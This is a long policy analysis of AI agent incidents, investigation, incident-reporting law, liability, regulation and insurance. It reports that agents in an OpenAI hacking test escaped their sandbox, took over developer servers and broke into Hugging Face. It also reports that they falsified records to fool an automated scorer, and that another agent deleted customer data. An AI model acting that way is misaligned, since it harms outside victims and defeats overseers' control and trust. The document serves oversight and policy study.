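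Members of Congress wanted OpenAI to disclose more. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. In the House, Greg Casar called OpenAI's reply to his questions insufficient because the company had not released its logs.

### What METR wants investigators to have

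On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR set out what a proper investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR wants companies to log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' or developer's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. In May, METR had already documented 44 such incidents across the industry.

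Investigators would ask which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards. They would also ask how the agents' reasoning developed, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for what in training caused the behaviour and judge whether the developer's remedies would remove it. METR expects the whole investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was one of these narrower ones, as the table shows.

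| Access that METR proposed | Why an investigator needs it | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | To test an explanation by changing one detail | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate events | To reconstruct what happened | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | To learn how the systems and data worked | Conversations with nine researchers |
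| Searching the training data with automated classifiers | To find out whether training had rewarded similar conduct | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest investigations, retraining without part of the data | To test whether that data caused the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

Companies will probably resist giving investigators access to training data most, because it could reveal how they build their models. Training data is also the hardest evidence to replace. A transcript of an agent attacking a server would not show that the developer had rewarded hundreds of smaller break-ins during training. Investigators could search the data under supervision on the company's machines, without taking it away, and publish only the number of matches.

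According to METR's summary, its proposal also covers how to share the findings. The arrangement at OpenAI, where the investigators stated openly whether anything important was missing, is a reasonable minimum. A better arrangement would let the company remove text only for specific reasons, such as an unrepaired security flaw or a genuine trade secret, and let someone else settle disagreements. The investigators should also mark every cut, so that readers can consider the number of cuts when they judge the report.

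METR's president, Chris Painter, told Hawley's Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His written testimony covered patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate further incidents. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Much of the hearing, however, concerned liability, and Hawley's view was that developers should face product liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

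METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on its inquiry into Anthropic's incidents. The list also omits the Hugging Face report, so the absence is weak evidence that METR has published nothing about the inquiry.

### What the law requires companies to report

Companies can report an incident to the authorities without being asked, and in some cases the law requires them to. Three laws are the most relevant to AI agents.

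| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; or certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
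| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Broadly the same events, after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

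None of the three requires an outside investigation. SB 53 requires little more than the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Article 73 goes further by requiring the provider to investigate the incident and cooperate with the authorities. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule is valuable for agents because a developer's natural reaction to an incident is to change the model or its instructions at once. But the article will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

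It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack met California's test. Nobody was hurt, and SB 53 limits "catastrophic" to risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground is deception, which must be aimed at getting around the developer's controls or monitoring, happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, and the agents did falsify records. But METR found that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. The state could reply that agents which escape their sandbox and take over their developer's servers have shown such a risk.

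All three deadlines also depend on what the company knows. OpenAI's agents were escaping its controls in May, but the company did not connect them with Hugging Face until 20 July. A company with poor monitoring therefore has longer to report, and one that never notices an incident does not have to report it at all. A legislature could reduce this problem by counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the incident.

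According to The Next Web, OpenAI itself has asked Congress for a broader duty that would require developers to give written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. That duty would have covered the events of June, weeks before anyone broke into Hugging Face. It might also produce so many notices that officials could not follow up most of them.

The nearest thing to a compulsory outside investigation is in the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But the Article 92 powers are for checking compliance and assessing large-scale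 risks, and the Commission does not have to use them after an incident. It is also unclear how far they apply to a research model that the developer never put on the market.

American officials have legal powers but lack a specialised body. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry, according to The Next Web. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, argue that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to establish the technical facts. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with groups such as METR. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill that would have government-accredited auditors check the most powerful models' security, which is different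 from investigating why something went wrong.

### How air accident investigation works

Arnold and Llerena compare their proposed body to the one that investigates plane crashes. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts these investigations. It also investigated the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

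The NTSB decides what to investigate and writes its own report. It can issue subpoenas, inspect wreckage and test equipment. It also needs help from the companies involved, because the people who built an aircraft understand it best. It can therefore make the manufacturer and the airline "parties" to the investigation, which lets their engineers contribute. Lawyers, insurers and people with claims cannot take part. When Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of an investigation in 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were gathering. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company could have cut off the investigators.

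The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Federal law bars the use of any part of its report in a civil action for damages. The NTSB's regulations interpret this ban as covering only the board's conclusions, including its view of the probable cause, so litigants can still use the investigators' factual reports. NTSB staff can also testify about facts they observed, but not about their opinions.

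In the Hugging Face incident, this system would have let investigators examine events from the first message in May through July. They could have questioned the staff who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and examined the research model with or without OpenAI's consent. Their report would have explained the failures without deciding whether OpenAI was negligent.

### Should the conclusions stay out of court?

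The main argument for keeping them out is that people speak more freely when what they say will not lead to an official finding against their employer. An engineer who ignored an alert may be the only person who can explain why it looked unimportant. If that explanation could cost the company millions, its lawyers will tell the engineer to say as little as possible. Other developers then lose the chance to learn from the mistake.

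OpenAI faces California's suit, which includes a dispute over subpoenas. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued it separately on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. OpenAI calls that case "completely without merit", as Liu reports. OpenAI also writes that it retained outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Companies often have investigators assist their lawyers in the hope that legal privilege will keep the results confidential, but this does not always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it.

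Another argument concerns fairness. Accident investigators can reach a conclusion on incomplete evidence, because a precaution may be worth recommending even if the cause is only probable. A jury might give that conclusion more weight than it deserves, and the company would have had no chance to cross-examine the investigators.

The burden falls on victims, and it would be heavier with AI agents than with aircraft. After a plane crash, the victims' own experts can often examine the wreckage. The evidence about an agent is mostly on its developer's computers, and outsiders may have no way to run the model. Repeating the analysis is also expensive. If a small firm lost $50,000 because an agent broke into its server, the computing that METR used in six days would cost eight times that amount. An official conclusion about the cause might be the only expert evidence the firm could afford.

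British law suggests that the exclusion is not essential. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a case about a passenger who died in a vintage biplane, the Court of Appeal allowed the family to rely on the official accident report in their claim against the pilot. The government had intervened to warn that this could make witnesses less willing to help investigators. Britain's air accident investigators have kept publishing reports since. That is only modest evidence about AI companies, which have fewer safety habits than airlines and more secrets to protect.

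The American rule covers only lawsuits for damages, so copying it word for word would also have an odd result. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which wants an injunction, could perhaps use an official report on the Hugging Face attack, but Hugging Face could not use the same report to recover its losses.

A better rule would protect what individual employees tell investigators and keep the investigators' opinions about the cause out of damages claims. Victims would have access to everything else, including the transcripts, alerts, settings and results of any experiments on the model. Only the court and the parties' experts would see trade secrets. The company would have to preserve all this evidence from the day it discovered the incident. Hugging Face could then prove from OpenAI's records that staff had seen the alert on 27 June and let the test continue, but it would still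 have to persuade the court that a careful company would have stopped the test.

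## Why impose requirements in advance instead of relying on lawsuits?

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to prevent harm only if it expects victims to sue and could pay them. Either condition can easily fail with AI agents. Requirements imposed in advance avoid this problem, but they cost money even where the danger is small, and officials may require the wrong thing. There is a good case for using both, with the strictest advance requirements for agents that could do more damage than their companies could pay for.

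In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with regulation on four factors. Lawsuits work well when a company knows more than officials about the risks of its work, because liability lets it choose its own precautions. They can also be cheaper to administer. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims might never sue. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

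### Companies that cannot pay

Suppose an agent that manages bookings for other businesses has a 5% chance each year of causing them a $1 million loss. Its deployer could spend $20,000 a year on a safeguard that cuts the chance to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss from $50,000 to $10,000 a year, a saving of twice its cost.

The deployer's own saving depends on how much it could pay before going bankrupt. The table assumes that the victims always sue and win.

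| Most the deployer could pay | Expected payments without the safeguard | Expected payments with it | Deployer's saving | Worth $20,000 to the deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| $500,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | Breaks even |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | No |

A deployer with $200,000 would skip the safeguard, and its victims would bear most of any loss. A low chance of being sued has the same effect. If victims sued only half the time, even a deployer that could pay the full $1 million would save just $20,000 by using the safeguard.

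In many trades, a small company can do only limited damage because it has few staff and little equipment. Agents weaken that limit. PocketOS was a small company, but one command from its agent disrupted car rental businesses that had never dealt with the agent. A legal requirement to install the safeguard would apply regardless of the deployer's wealth, although someone would have to check that deployers complied.

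### Victims who do not sue

Before suing, a victim has to notice the harm, trace it to an agent and find out which company is behind it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Only seven had published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six used browser signatures and network addresses that made their traffic look human. A business that lost data to one of those six might well blame a human intruder.

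*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. Either deployers have caused little harm so far or their victims are not suing, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals. Lawsuits involving AI rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). But most AI lawsuits have been about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, not agents that damage other people's systems.

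### Who understands the risks?

Developers have test results that officials lack, and deployers know which of their own records matter. A regulator without this knowledge might require every deployer to buy the $20,000 safeguard, including those whose agents could lose only $100,000. For these deployers, the safeguard would prevent $4,000 of harm a year, which is $16,000 less than it costs. If nobody would otherwise buy it, the requirement would do more good than harm only when more than about 44% of deployers had the dangerous kind of agent.

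However, the companies' advantage is smaller than it looks. Crane did not know what his own token could do. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers, whose business is estimating risk, have little claims data on agents. Some precautions also require little knowledge of how agents fail. For example, a regulator could require hosting companies to make deletions reversible for 48 hours without predicting why an agent might delete something.

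### What each system costs to run

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) argues that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation because a court examines a company's precautions only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check companies that may never cause any. For 100 deployers like the one in the example, there would be about five lawsuits a year but 100 inspections.

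Lawsuits lose their cost advantage if each one is expensive enough. At $2,000 per inspection and $100,000 per lawsuit, 100 inspections would cost $200,000 and five lawsuits would cost $500,000. A lawsuit about an agent could easily cost that much, judging by how much computing METR's investigation needed.

Shavell's factors therefore support advance rules more strongly for some agents than for others. If an agent only sorts its deployer's invoices, most of its mistakes will hurt the deployer, which already has a reason to be careful. The case for advance rules is much stronger when an agent can delete customers' data or access strangers' servers.

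### How rules and lawsuits support each other

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly by itself and that using both is generally better. A regulator can set a minimum standard that makes sense for nearly every company, and the threat of lawsuits can push the riskier ones to do more.

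Advance rules also make lawsuits easier to win. If the law requires a deployer to record approvals and permissions, a victim can use those records to prove who was careless. Without such a rule, a careless company might be better off keeping no records. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a breach of a mandatory safety rule can also lead a court to presume that a product was defective.

Official guidance can also help victims, because a court may use it as a measure of reasonable care. A company that ignored the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on approving deletions, for example, would need a good explanation, and pointing to common practice might not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the crews would have received warnings if they had had working radios. Most tug companies did not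 supply radios at the time, but the court still found the owners liable.

Lawsuits can in turn improve the rules. They make internal documents public and address harms that no official anticipated. Regulators can then use what they learn from these cases to write rules for other companies.

### Should compliance protect a company from lawsuits?

Some American lawmakers want to reward companies for taking precautions by limiting lawsuits against them. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from liability and require them to disclose how they trained and specified their models. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, a qualifying developer would be immune from civil liability for certain errors by its AI product. The documents it describes include a "model card", which covers the model's training data, test methods,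 intended uses and limitations. California's proposed SB 813 would instead have let private bodies certify AI models and shielded the owners of certified models from claims for injury or property damage.

A liability shield would give companies legal certainty. Without one, a developer that has paid for an audit and fixed the problems auditors found may still face a jury that knows how the accident happened and thinks it was easy to foresee. Protection from that risk could persuade more companies to join a voluntary scheme and disclose weaknesses they would otherwise hide from opposing lawyers.

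The newsletter Material Tech objects that SB 813 would remove companies' main incentive to make their systems safe before release. The objection is strongest for precautions the rules do not mention. Suppose the deployer in the example has installed the required safeguard, leaving a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. Another measure, costing $3,000 a year, would halve that chance and so reduce expected harm by $5,000. A solvent deployer that expected to be sued would buy it, but one shielded from liability would have no financial reason to.

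The PocketOS case illustrates the same problem. If a rule had required hosting companies to offer tokens with limited access, Railway would have complied, because it offered four levels. A shield could then have protected it from claims about the process that gave Crane a token with full access.

A better compromise is to treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care that a victim can rebut, for example by proving that the company knew of a danger the rules missed. American courts already generally treat compliance with safety statutes this way. A company would get some benefit from following the rules but would still have a reason to act on other dangers it knew about.

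A draft federal bill from 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the bill would shield the licensed organisations that carry out the audits. This could attract more auditors, but auditors would also risk less by approving a dangerous system.

### How insurance could change the incentives

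In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell asks whether liability insurance undermines the law by paying the penalties that are supposed to discourage harm. The answer depends largely on whether the insurer checks its customers' precautions. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, full cover for the deployer in the example would cost $50,000 a year without the safeguard and $10,000 with it. If the insurer checked, the deployer could save $40,000 in premiums by spending $20,000 on the safeguard. If the insurer charged the same price either way, the deployer would lose that incentive.

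Deployers that cannot pay for the harm they cause have the least reason to buy insurance. The deployer with $200,000 would pay $30,000 a year for the safeguard and full cover, but its expected payments without either would be only $10,000. To solve this problem with insurance, a legislature would probably have to make it compulsory, as it commonly is for drivers.

### The exclusions of January 2026

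General liability insurance covers a business against claims by outsiders for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Many American insurers use standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their wording:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
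- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as any machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition. The exclusions may make little difference in a case like PocketOS, because standard general liability policies already exclude electronic data from their definition of property. They matter more if an agent's instructions cause a warehouse machine to injure someone.

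Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all. In July, he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of filings of such exclusions early in the year. It adds that insurers often file wording with state regulators to keep it available and may never use it. Some insurers' exclusions are broader than ISO's. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies such as directors' liability, applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone.

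Cyber insurance is a more obvious source of cover, but it usually requires a security event such as unauthorised access. Claims Journal reports that insurers are mostly clarifying how these policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. Cover is harder to establish when there is no attacker and an agent does damage with access that its deployer gave it. PocketOS would have had this problem, because its insurer could have argued for months over whether the agent's use of a valid token was unauthorised. Technology liability policies may not help either. According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, they protect companies that provide technology services, so many deployers lack cover for what their AI does.

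If an insurance policy does not mention AI, the insurer and the policyholder may not know whether it covers harm caused by an agent. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance designed for agents and so benefits from doubts about conventional policies.

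Insurers also worry that many customers could suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will nearly always pay between $3 million and $18 million a year. If every deployer uses the same model and one flaw affects them all, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, and judged deployers' dependence on a few models to be the clearest new problem for insurers. The danger is realistic because nearly all the agents in Staufer's index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

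### What insurers ask for in return

AIUC's insurance depends on a standard called AIUC-1. Independent auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and a safer agent can get better terms (Fortune, 2025). This is similar to the example, where the premium reflects the safeguard. AIUC has a conflict of interest because it gains customers by certifying agents, but it would lose money if the agents it insured led to many claims.

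Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block dangerous tool calls and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). By contrast, Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Testudo planned to insure, without lengthy audits, businesses that use other companies' generative AI. Skipping lengthy audits makes cover easier to buy but gives Testudo less information about its customers' safeguards.

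Insurers could also demand the wrong safeguards. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally claims that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence to underwriters, so the figure needs independent checking. The general point is plausible, because a control that keeps intruders out will not stop an agent that already has access.

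Private insurance is unlikely to cover the worst cases. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of AIUC's report, suggests that covering catastrophes such as the collapse of critical infrastructure may require a fund shared by developers, special bonds or government support.

### How much developers disclose

Insurers, customers and courts can reward safeguards only if they can find out about them. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. Only Claude Code had public information of all eight kinds.

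| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Isolation from the rest of the computer | 9 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |

These figures measure what developers disclose, not how safe their agents are. A developer may have good safeguards that it does not describe, and the researchers did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index also describes the market as it was a year ago, but it is still good evidence that voluntary disclosure left buyers with little information.

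### Objections to advance rules

Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. A $20,000 safeguard costs 4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500,000, but only 0.02% for one that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies would be a poor answer, because they are also the least able to pay for harm. Basing the requirements on what an agent can do would be better, because a small company could then avoid most of the cost by giving its agent less access. Legislators could also put some duties on the hosting company or developer, which can often prevent the same harm more cheaply for thousands of customers.

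Companies may also produce the required documents without becoming safer. Of the 30 agents in Staufer's index, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, but these mostly concerned general data security. HubSpot, for example, reported that a security firm had tested its agents, but published neither the methods nor the results. A regulator can reduce this problem by testing outcomes. For example, it can learn more by sending a deletion command to a copy of a database than by reading a policy about deletions.

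Detailed rules can be out of date before they apply. The EU's logging duties for high-risk systems will start more than six years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when few people were using agents. Private standards can change faster. AIUC-1's test scenarios change every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Legislators could put lasting aims in the law, such as keeping deleted data recoverable, and leave the technical methods to a standard that experts revise regularly.

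The most serious objection is that the evidence for most safeguards comes from simulations and short experiments rather than comparisons of real losses. This matters less for cheap measures. If the $20,000 safeguard cut the chance of a loss only from 5% to 3%, half the expected improvement, it would still prevent $20,000 of harm on average and break even. An expensive licensing system would need much stronger evidence.

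Insurance claims could eventually provide some of that evidence. GovAI cites the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists began studying settled malpractice claims in the 1980s. They found that breathing problems caused many of the worst injuries and that better monitoring could have prevented most of these. To build a similar collection for agents, insurers would need to record each agent's access, approval settings and safeguards in a consistent form, including for customers that never made a claim.
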